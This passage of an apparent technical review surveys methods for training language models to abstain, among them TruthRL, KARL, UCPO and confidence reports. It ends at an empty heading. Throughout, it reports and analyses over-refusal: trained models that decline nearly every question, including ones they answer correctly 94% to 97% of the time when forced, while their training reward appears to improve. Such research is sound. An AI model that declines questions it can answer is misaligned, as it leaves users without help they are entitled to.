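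The model seems to have become more willing to decline questions in general. If its internal scores for answerable and unanswerable questions each follow a bell curve, the centres of the two curves were about 1.1 standard deviations apart before the rewriting and 1.0 after it, so the model got no better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. Some of the extra refusals were probably justified, because the benchmark's labels don't depend on what a particular model knows.

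Luo and colleagues argue that the change was targeted, because abstention rose most on the kinds of question they used for the ranking and much less on questions that lacked context. They compared only questions the model should decline. To reduce over-abstention with this method, researchers would have to rank training examples by how much they make a model decline questions it can answer, and then rewrite the highest-ranked ones.

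## Can the training objective penalise needless refusals?

The loss in supervised tuning does not penalise the model for declining a question it could have answered, however well the examples are chosen. Several groups have added such a penalty, either to the loss or to the reward in reinforcement learning. Models trained with it withhold fewer correct answers, but it is much less certain that developers can use it to set how often a model declines.

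### A token that means "I don't know"

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) gave models a new token that stands for "I don't know", then continued the models' original training on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, without labels or specially written questions.

At each step, the model predicts the next token from the ones before it. If its top prediction is wrong, the loss moves a share s of the target from the right token to the new one:

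s = 0.5 × (1 − p(right token) ÷ p(top token))

loss = −(1 − s) log p(right token) − s log p(new token)

Suppose the model is predicting the last word of "Paris is the capital of France". If it gives "Germany" 40% and "France" 10%, s is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.375. Training then pushes the model towards giving "France" 62.5% and the new token 37.5%.

If the top prediction is right, the loss instead includes a penalty for any probability on the new token:

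loss = −log p(right token) − log(1 − p(new token))

The penalty is 0.36 if the model gives the new token 30%, and 0.05 if it gives 5%.

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with and without this penalty. Without it, the model used the new token on more of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Adding it removed few justified refusals. However, the formula as written counts the top prediction as wrong once the new token overtakes the right answer, so the penalty stops applying when refusal becomes the most likely response. After that, only the factor of 0.5 protects the right answer, by keeping more than half of the target probability on it.

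The results varied a lot between tests. On TriviaQA, rewritten as sentences to complete, Mistral 7B got 52.0% right both before and after the training. Wrong answers fell from 48% to about 20%, and the model declined the other 28%. On PopQA, a set of questions built from simple facts, right answers fell by 42% despite the penalty, from 35.5% to 20.5%, while wrong answers fell from 64.5% to about 6%. The model still chose well which PopQA questions to decline, since declining that many at random would have left only 9% right.

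One reason may be that the loss treats every unpredictable word as missing knowledge. If a model predicts "kitchen" where a story has "garden", it isn't missing a fact, but the loss still trains it to express ignorance. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the method only to words such as names. When they tested the model on summarisation, they had to ignore the new token because it was likely to appear somewhere in any long text.

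### Ranking an answer above a refusal

A loss on ordinary text has no information about whether a model can answer a whole question. Preference training can use that information, as Cheng and colleagues did when they built pairs of better and worse responses from their ten-out-of-ten labels. *Rejection Improves Reliability* proposes a gentler rule, which it calls reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback. The model answers each question several times, and the results determine which pair it learns from:

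- If every answer is right, a right answer beats a refusal.
- If some are right, a right answer beats a wrong one.
- If none is right, a refusal beats a wrong answer.

A question that the model gets right nine times in ten is never used as an example of when to decline. The preference pairs train a reward model, and PPO then trains the language model on its scores. For questions without an answer key, the method uses agreement among the model's answers instead of correctness, and ranks an answer above a refusal if more than about half of them agree.

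The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama 2 7B Chat answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer, for generated arithmetic problems and for the school word problems of GSM8K. The simple rule gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Training | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 / 59.4 / 4.5 | 24.6 / 73.8 / 1.6 |
| Simple rule | 27.6 / 32.4 / 40.0 | 8.6 / 40.4 / 51.0 |
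| Knowledge feedback | 31.9 / 11.9 / 56.2 | 17.0 / 40.4 / 42.6 |

On arithmetic, knowledge feedback made the model decline more often than the simple rule did, yet the model kept more of its right answers, so it was better at choosing which questions to decline. On GSM8K, the two models made equally many errors, but the one trained with knowledge feedback gave twice as many right answers. This comparison is less fair because only that model was trained on GSM8K questions. Even with that training, its share of right answers there fell by 7.6 points, nearly a third of its starting level.

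### Putting a price on abstaining

The simple rule in that table is a three-way reward, and later work has made much more of it. Let a right answer earn +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r. If the model has a chance p of being right, then:

expected reward for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

answering is worthwhile when 2p − 1 > r, that is, when p > (1 + r)/2

If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal r, a model that maximises its reward should answer when its chance of being right is above 75% for r = +0.5, 50% for r = 0 and 25% for r = −0.5. This reward penalises needless refusals without anyone labelling them. When r is 0, refusing a question that the model gets right 90% of the time lowers its average reward by 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 for a question it gets right 55% of the time.

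Only the differences between the rewards for right answers, refusals and wrong answers affect when a model should answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 10%. The trained models do seem willing to answer when they are unlikely to be right, since they got only 12% to 13% of the SimpleQA questions they attempted right. On TriviaQA, which was used in training, Qwen3-4B's right answers rose from 33.7% to between 41% and 45%, depending on the training version, and its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to between 19% and 29%.

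*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the three-way reward with r at 0 and trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes a group of responses to each question. GRPO makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. A refusal therefore becomes less likely when most of the group's answers are right, and more likely when the others are wrong. Wei and colleagues found that, during training, refusals became rarer in groups that included a right answer and more common in groups with only wrong answers and refusals.

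Training used CRAG, a set of factual questions, and testing used CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives the average percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined. "Right answers only" is the same training, except that the reward treats an abstention as a wrong answer.

| Model and training | From memory | With documents |
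|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right answers only | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, R-Tuning | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 | 37.7 / 35.6 / 26.7 |
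| Qwen2.5 7B, right answers only | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

Compared with prompting Llama, training it with TruthRL reduced right answers from memory by about one point and wrong answers by 33. But reinforcement learning also makes a model better at answering, so this comparison understates the loss of right answers. A better comparison is a model given the same training but trained only for right answers. TruthRL gave 15% to 35% fewer right answers than that model. Some of the lost right answers may have become wrong ones, but most probably became refusals.

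The best evidence that TruthRL penalises needless refusals comes from GSM8K, which was not in the training data. Before training, the model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%, even though Wei and colleagues had labelled a question "I don't know" only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. After TruthRL, the model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

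### Does changing the price change how often the model declines?

In theory, a developer who wants fewer refusals can lower r. Wei and colleagues tried this by retraining Llama 3.1 8B at three values of r and testing it on CRAG with documents.

| r | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

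The model refused more often as r, the value of abstaining, increased. Raising r from 0 to +0.5 made it decline another 9.7% of the questions, which removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 of wrong ones. The model had therefore been getting about 63% of those questions right. This fits the prediction that it should switch from answering to declining only when its chance of being right is between 50% and 75%. When r rose from −0.5 to 0, the model had been getting 13% of the newly declined questions right, which is below the predicted 25% to 50%.

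Zhang and colleagues ran the same test more widely in October 2026 and got a different result. They trained three models separately on each of three question sets to answer from memory, using the same three values of r. The table gives coverage, the share of questions answered.

| Model and questions | r = +0.5 | r = 0 | r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 47.0% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
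| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 23.2% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, Natural Questions | 46.4% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, PopQA | 19.0% | 20.1% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 76.7% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 75.5% | 77.5% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 45.5% | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 92.4% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

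Changing the reward for abstention moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage was 45.5% with a bonus for abstaining and 38.2% with a penalty, the opposite of the intended effect. Llama answered about 28% of questions correctly in both cases, but it made more errors with the bonus, about 18% compared with 11% with the penalty.

The effect was also abrupt. When Zhang and colleagues tried lower values of r with Qwen2.5, the model answered nearly everything at r = −1, where an abstention earns the same reward as a wrong answer. Coverage dropped sharply at r = −0.9, even though answering still has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being correct is above 5%. Raising r further changed coverage little. This is probably partly because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group. In a group with only wrong answers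 and refusals, the division cancels out the size of the gap between their rewards, so an r of −0.9 pushes the model towards refusing as hard as an r of +0.5.

Other details of the training seem to matter more than r. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, also trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with the TruthRL reward at r = 0, and the model then declined 53.6% of the test questions in that set. The same model declined 22.5% in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, which also trained on Natural Questions, and 25.3% in that of Wei and colleagues, which trained on CRAG. For Qwen2.5 7B, the three figures were 83.0%, 49.4% and 51.5%. For both models, the rate in *KARL* was about 30 points higher than in the other two experiments, though all three nominally gave the same reward for abstaining.

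### Charging for a refusal only when the model knew

A three-way reward gives an abstention the same value on every question. A more direct penalty for needless refusals would depend on whether the model could have answered. Wei and colleagues tried this with the labels they had made for R-Tuning. In the strict version, abstaining earned +1 if all 256 sampled answers had been wrong and −1 otherwise. With documents, Llama then got 50.0% right and 38.3% wrong, averaged over the four question sets, and declined the remaining 11.7%. Its share of right answers was only 2.2 points lower than when it was trained for right answers alone. But it made twice as many errors as ordinary TruthRL, presumably because a single right answer in 256 was enough for abstaining to be penalised, so the labels seldom rewarded it.

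In a milder version, a refusal earned 0 on questions that the model had answered correctly at least once. This version got 42.1% of answers right, against 44.4% for ordinary TruthRL, with the same share of errors. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model kept learning.

Gao and colleagues judge whether the model knows an answer from the group of responses that GRPO already samples for each question, rather than from fixed labels. If any response in the group is right, right answers earn +1 and both wrong answers and refusals earn −1. If none is right, refusals earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. Refusing a question can therefore go from rewarded to penalised as soon as the model learns the answer.

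In a group of five responses, a refusal earns +1 only if the other four all fail. If those four all attempt an answer, answering has the higher expected reward when p, the chance of being correct, exceeds (1 − p)⁴, which happens above about 28%. TruthRL's threshold is 50%, so KARL should make a model answer more often than TruthRL does.

The penalty for a needless refusal works only while the model keeps trying to answer. If some of the other four responses are refusals, the group is less likely to include a right answer, so refusing gets a higher reward on average. A model that refused every question would get +1 every time, the highest possible reward. Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, they keep the model answering by giving +1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else on part of the data, and they use the group-based reward on the rest. In the second, they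 use the group-based reward on all the data.

They trained on Natural Questions and tested Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, ARC and the biomedical questions of BioASQ. Their version of knowledge feedback applied DPO to the preference pairs instead of using a reward model. Each table cell gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined.

| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC |
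|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 71.6 / 27.1 / 1.3 | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 |
| Right answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 76.8 / 23.2 / 0 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0 | 82.4 / 17.6 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 55.4 / 8.7 / 35.9 | 27.9 / 6.5 / 65.6 | 10.3 / 1.9 / 87.8 |
| Knowledge feedback | 28.7 / 40.6 / 30.7 | 57.6 / 19.2 / 23.2 | 43.3 / 29.1 / 27.6 | 54.9 / 39.9 / 5.2 |
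| TruthRL | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 61.4 / 6.3 / 32.3 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 67.9 / 8.6 / 23.5 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1 |

KARL gave more right answers than TruthRL on all four sets and somewhat more wrong ones. On BioASQ it answered another 24.2% of the questions and got about 77% of those right. TruthRL's reward should have taught the model to answer these questions too, since it favours answering when the chance of being right is above 50%. On Natural Questions, KARL gave 24% fewer right answers than a model trained only for right answers, and TruthRL gave 38% fewer.

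Some of KARL's lead may come from an unusually cautious TruthRL run. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Llama trained with TruthRL got about 51% of Natural Questions right and 26% wrong. Both figures are about nine points higher than KARL's 42.7% and 16.7%, and it's not obvious which result is better. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts and graders, but it suggests that the choice between the two rewards matters less than it appears from the table.

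### Stating the price in the prompt

A wrong answer does more harm in medicine than in a quiz, so developers may want models with different levels of caution. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) use Reinforced Hesitation, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and varies the penalty λ for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and about 91% for λ = 10.

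Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each penalty on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, errors fell below 2%, but the model declined about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones. Many of those refusals were needless. When they gave the same model the declined puzzles again, which works much like a forced-answer test, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

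On MATH, a set of competition problems, the penalty changed Qwen3.5-4B's behaviour more gradually. With no penalty, the model got about 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With λ = 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, so errors fell by almost half with little loss of right answers. With λ = 10, errors fell to 2.75%, but the model declined 34.4% of the problems and its right answers fell to about 63%. Roughly three quarters of those refusals replaced a right answer. A forced-answer test would count them as needless, but a model with a 75% chance of being right should decline if the reward favours answering only when that chance is above 91%. No objective can remove such refusals while its penalty for errors remains that high.

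Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, and telling an ordinary model about the penalty doesn't work well. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 commercial and open models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions and had error rates above 10%. The researchers then trained a single model on MATH, picking one of the five penalties at random and stating it in the prompt. This model declined only slightly more often as the stated penalty rose, and it didn't match the separately trained models.

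Arora and colleagues had much more success with a method they call GracefulRL. Their reward gives 1 for a right answer, c for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering pays above a chance of c. They don't maximise the expected reward, because they found that ordinary training on it can end with a model that declines everything. They maximise this instead:

(1 − c) × log(chance of a right answer) + c × log(1 − chance of a wrong answer)

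The logarithms make the objective fall sharply as the chance of a right answer approaches zero. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p whenever it tries, and training can change only how often it tries. If p is at least c, the objective is highest when the model always tries, as with the ordinary reward. Below c, it is highest when the model tries a share (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. At c = 0.8, a model that solves a problem one time in five should try it a quarter of the time, whereas the expected reward is highest if it never tries. The objective therefore allows some extra errors so that the model doesn't give up altogether.

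Arora and colleagues used this objective to train the maths model they tested on *AbstentionBench*. The model's five caution instructions correspond to values of c from 0 to 0.8. On AIME problems, moving from the least to the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model can't have solved more than 20.9% of the problems at the least cautious setting, so it lost at least about 15% of its right answers. That is a moderate false-abstention rate, given that the share of problems it declined rose by about 70 percentage points.

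Every AIME problem has an answer, so these refusals were responses to difficulty. In one, the model gave up on a counting problem because it doubted it could finish by hand in the time allowed. Most of the refusals were justified, since the model would have got the great majority of these problems wrong. It isn't clear why GracefulRL responds to the prompt so much better than the single Reinforced Hesitation model. The two differ in their objective, their starting model and how the prompt expresses caution.

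Arora and colleagues also found a case in which rewarding caution increased success. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to play Minesweeper, where a player uncovers squares one at a time and loses on hitting a mine. Ending the game without hitting a mine or finishing the board counted as abstaining. With no reward for abstaining, the model finished 67.4% of 500 test boards and hit a mine on 17.0%. With a reward of c = 0.5, it finished 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%. They suggest that safe moves lead to positions that are easier to finish. This does not apply to trivia questions, because declining one gives the model no information that would help it answer.

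## Why do some rewards drive a model to decline almost everything?

A three-way reward should make a model decline only the questions it would probably get wrong. In several experiments published in 2026, models trained on such rewards ended up declining nearly everything, including questions they could still answer when forced to. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed explanation in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They argue that as a model answers less often, the reward for answering and the usual safeguard against drastic change both have less effect on it.

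### Two forces that fade together

Che and colleagues treat declining as an action with its own probability. Let p be the chance that the model answers a question, and q the chance that its answer is right. Mohamadi and colleagues' rewards are 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so the average reward for answering is m = q − λ(1 − q). At the λ of 4.5 in Che and colleagues' main experiments, answering earns more than declining on average only if q is above about 82%.

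Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, v = ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 0 when p is 50% and about −4.6 when p is 1%. The reward pushes v up or down with a force of:

p(1 − p) × m

The factor p(1 − p) appears because a small change in the log-odds hardly moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 tries. A model that almost never answers rarely gets the reward for a correct answer, so it learns very little from that reward.

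Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should stop this. The penalty is a weight β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities are from the old one's. If the original model usually answered, the penalty ought to pull the new one back towards answering. With v₀ for the original log-odds, the pull is:

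β × p(1 − p) × (v₀ − v)

This contains the same factor, p(1 − p). The distance v₀ − v grows as the model drifts away, but much more slowly than p(1 − p) shrinks. If p falls from 88% to 0.01%, the distance grows from 0 to about 11, while the factor becomes about 1,000 times smaller. So both forces that could restore answering become very weak at the same time.

The penalty for declining everything is also small in total. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, it comes to about 2.1β per question. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the usual range for β, so the penalty is at most about 0.1 points per question. If answering loses a point or more on average, the penalty is much smaller than that loss. Swapping the two models in the KL formula would give a penalty that grows without limit as the model stops answering, but developers don't normally use this version. Even then,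 the answer rate in the experiment's set-up would be well under 1%.

### When a model collapses

A model drifts to declining everything only if three conditions hold together, and Che and colleagues show that removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the class of models they analyse:

- Answering every question loses reward on average.
- The questions share a common readout, meaning that the model turns its internal signals into a choice in the same way for all of them, so training on one question changes how likely it is to answer others.
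- Declining is a separate action that the model takes or doesn't take during training.

Suppose 80% of a model's training questions are hard and the other 20% are easy. It gets the hard ones right 25% of the time and the easy ones right 95% of the time. With λ = 4.5, answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.7, so answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question. If each question had its own v, v would fall for the hard questions and rise for the easy ones, and the model would end up declining roughly the right questions. But if all the questions share part of v, the losses on hard questions lower it for the easy ones too. By the time the model has stopped losing points on the hard questions, it answers the easy ones so rarely that their rewards can no longer raise v.

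As the model learns to decline almost everything, its average reward rises from −2.4 towards 0, which would look like progress to a developer watching the reward during training. In the mathematical model, the gap to zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

A model that declines almost everything may eventually start answering again. Its chance of answering falls further on hard questions than on easy ones, so easy questions slowly make up more of the few it still answers. Once those answers earn more reward than they lose, the common part of v starts to rise again. In Che and colleagues' simulations, the time this takes varied by more than five orders of magnitude, depending on the penalty and on how well the model could tell easy questions from hard ones.

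### Silence on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the training questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. It had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for declining, so the researchers could directly read its probability of answering.

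They then measured that probability on 500 held-out easy questions. Within ten training steps, the median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. To check whether the model had forgotten the answers, they made it answer each question 256 times at several points in training. It was still right 94% to 97% of the time. This unusually thorough forced-answer test shows a false-abstention rate close to 100% on most of these questions.

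The control repeated the training with the same random choices but removed the rewards for the hard questions, while keeping the penalty for moving away from the original model on all of them. The median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000. Since the rewards on hard questions were the only difference, they must have caused the model to decline easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the size of the reward's gradient (the signal that training uses to change the model) was zero on a fixed set of test prompts, compared with 108 in the control. The penalty's gradient was also nearly zero in the collapsed runs.

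One run with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ended differently. The table gives the median probability of answering questions that the model could answer.

| Model and training | Start | After ten steps | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, full rewards | 1.000 | at most 0.008 | at most 0.00002 |
| 1.5 billion, no rewards on hard questions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7 billion, full rewards | 0.555 | about 0.0001 | 1.0 |
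| 7 billion, no rewards on hard questions | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

The larger model over-abstained even before training. When the prompt offered the option to decline, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. During training it declined almost everything for about 6,000 steps, then partially recovered somewhere between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the average ended at 0.65. A developer who stopped at step 5,000 would have had a useless model and no sign that more training would help. There was only one run at this size, so it isn't clear how typical the recovery is.

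### What normalising does to the penalty

The experiment above did not use GRPO, the method behind TruthRL and most of its successors, so GRPO can't be the root cause. But GRPO does distort the intended penalty. It encourages or discourages each response according to its advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

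Suppose a model writes eight responses, of which seven decline and one is wrong. With a penalty of 4.5, the average reward is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49. The wrong answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, is therefore −2.65. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, and the advantage is again −2.65. One right answer among seven refusals gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, a mistake counts as much as a success, whatever penalty the developer chose. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, although with a penalty of 4.5 it should answer only above 82%.

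This pushes the model to answer too often on questions between those two thresholds. When the model answers often, normalising keeps the intended threshold, so training lowers the answer rate on these questions. When answers are rare, training raises it. In theory the rate settles where the two regimes meet, at about one divided by the group size, so how often the model declines depends on the number of responses per question and very little on the penalty. Che and colleagues tested part of this by training only a four-parameter gate on a number read from the unchanged model. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same push, and the point where the regimes meet moved by a factor of 3.8 when the group grew fourfold.

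For questions the model usually gets wrong, normalising makes it move faster towards declining every time. When all the responses in a group decline, they earn the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. If the model answers only 0.1% of the time, this happens in 99% of groups of eight. Some GRPO variants discard these groups and sample more. According to Che and colleagues, this doesn't help, because the model collapses after the same number of sampled responses, but in fewer training steps.

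Gao and colleagues had met the same problem in practice and named it the "abstention trap". When they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with the ordinary three-way reward, refusals rose sharply early in training, and the models often ended up declining every question. They traced this to groups containing only wrong answers and refusals, in which a refusal always gets a positive advantage. At the start of training, these were the most common of the groups that teach a model anything about declining. The first stage of their training is meant to stop such groups from pushing the model toward refusal. However, the finished TruthRL models in their comparison still answered some of the Natural Questions, so not every run can have ended with a model that declined everything.

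### Rewards that adjust during training

In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition-style mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value in between for saying "uncertain". When that value was 0.5 or higher, Llama 3.1 8B's share of "uncertain" responses rose to 100% during training. The share for Qwen3-8B, which is far better at mathematics, stayed close to 0%.

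Zeng and colleagues attribute over-abstention to a bias in GRPO's normalisation, but the reward itself explains part of what they describe. By their formula, an "uncertain" response gets a negative advantage when the share of right answers among the attempts exceeds the reward for uncertainty, which is exactly when answering has the higher expected reward. Llama averaged only 19% correct across five mathematics tests, so a reward of 0.5 for uncertainty should make it decline most of the problems.

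It did go too far on the easier problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the untrained model got 46% right. If the reported F1 score is the usual harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on answered ones, that fell to about 16% with a reward of 0.5 and about 7% with 0.8. (The share of "uncertain" responses was lower on the tests than in training, as Zeng and colleagues point out, so these figures aren't zero.)

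Their remedy, UCPO, compares right and wrong answers only with each other, so refusals no longer affect how training treats an answer. An "uncertain" response gets the advantage of a right answer multiplied by γ:

γ = Pw ÷ (Pu + Pw) × (1 − Pu) − Pr ÷ (Pr + Pw) × Pu

Here Pr, Pw and Pu are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses in the group. In a group of eight with two right, four wrong and two uncertain responses, γ is about 0.42, and training encourages uncertainty. With one right, one wrong and six uncertain, γ is about −0.34, and training discourages it. The model therefore gains less by declining the more often it declines.

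This worked well on MATH500, where, by the same calculation, Llama still got about 45% right while its wrong answers fell from 54% to about 29%. When Zeng and colleagues removed only the changing γ, the model said "uncertain" about 80% of the time on both the mathematics tests and a pair of general multiple-choice tests, compared with 39% and 47%, respectively, when γ changed.

UCPO did worse on factual questions. Zhang and colleagues reran its training on three models and three sets of trivia and search questions. They compared the results with those of the same models without UCPO training, using a separate confidence estimate to withhold enough answers to match UCPO's coverage. On average, 32.0% of UCPO's answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% when the filter used semantic entropy and 26.1% when it used a probe of the model's activations. The UCPO-trained models were therefore worse at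 choosing what to answer than the original models with a filter.

One reason may be that UCPO skips any group of sampled responses without at least one right and one wrong answer, so a model that gets every sampled answer to a question wrong gets no signal to decline it. This would matter most on PopQA, where many subjects are obscure. After UCPO, Qwen2.5 7B answered 37% of PopQA questions and got 61% of those wrong, yet it answered only 15% of the easier Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues also sampled five responses per question, while Zeng and colleagues sampled eight, and using fewer samples makes skipped groups more common.

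*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change to TruthRL. It estimates a question's difficulty from s, the share of attempted answers in its group that are right, and aims to give abstaining a reward of 1 − 2s, which is +1 if every attempt failed and −1 if every attempt succeeded. Using that number directly as the reward would also change the average and spread that GRPO uses for the answers. In a group of eight with one right answer, three wrong ones and four refusals, the right answer's advantage would fall from about 1.9 to 1.3, so the model would learn less from it on a hard question, where right answers are rare. TIAR instead calculates the usual advantages and then adds 1 − 2s to those of the refusals only.

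The adjustment leaves the threshold at 50%, because the reward for declining, 1 − 2s, exceeds the expected reward for answering, 2s − 1, only when s is below one half. It strengthens the incentive on both sides of that threshold, so it penalises needless refusals on easy questions more heavily but also pushes the model harder towards refusing difficult ones. It has no effect on a group in which every response declines.

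TIAR improved only slightly on TruthRL. It had a higher F1 score for abstention on 17 of the 31 question sets in *AbstentionBench*, about what one would expect by chance, and accuracy was practically the same (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from one run of 20 training steps on 656 questions. Both measures dropped sharply when Pan and colleagues multiplied the adjustment by 0.3, but not when they multiplied it by 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that either the training or the measurements are unstable.

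A third method adjusts the reward for refusing across a whole batch of questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information before answering, first estimates how often the model gets each question right without abstaining. It sets a higher starting reward for refusing questions the model is less likely to get right. The reward then falls, to as little as −1 in severe cases, if the model refuses more often than these estimates predict, and rises if it refuses too rarely. This should detect a collapse early, since a model that declines everything far exceeds its expected refusal rate. But that expected rate comes from a model tested before this training, so it could go out of date as the model learns, as fixed labels do.

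### Answer everything, then filter

Che and colleagues think that adjusting the reward for abstention treats the symptom. Their repair removes abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and also produces a confidence report c between 0 and 1. Users see the answer only if c is above the threshold that suits their penalty for errors. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training reward is:

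2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The last part is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a stated probability is from what happened. On average, a model earns the most reward from it by reporting its true chance of being right. Because the model always reports a probability, training always has something to correct, so neither the reward nor the signal to answer well fades.

The term 2Y is necessary because rewarding only honest confidence reports would favor models that know less. Without 2Y, a model that gets 30% of questions right and reports 30% confidence averages 0.79, while one that gets everything wrong and reports zero confidence averages 1. With 2Y, the averages are 1.39 and 1, so the more accurate model scores higher.

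The simulations used two kinds of questions, which the model answered correctly 90% and 20% of the time. When the model could tell the two kinds apart well, the best policy at λ = 4.5 was to answer 46.9% of questions. Training with a reward for abstaining led the model to answer none, while the confidence report led it to answer 44.2%. At λ = 1, neither method made the model decline almost everything, because answering every question no longer lost points on average.

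The results with real models point the same way but are harder to interpret. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% in three runs, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, in a single run, coverage reached 98%, accuracy reached 94%, and the average squared error of the confidence reports was 0.05. If the accuracy and the error describe the same questions, a model that reported 94% confidence every time would do almost as well, with an error of 0.055. These figures don't show whether the reports are low on the hard questions, which is the important test.

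Che and colleagues acknowledge most of the other limits. All the live tests used Qwen2.5 models and short factual questions, with training sets built to make answering everything a losing policy. The model had to choose between two tokens at the start, and the tests did not cover refusals in ordinary sentences. The confidence reports came from a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, so it is unknown whether a model could learn to state its confidence in words in the same way.

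### Why TruthRL didn't collapse

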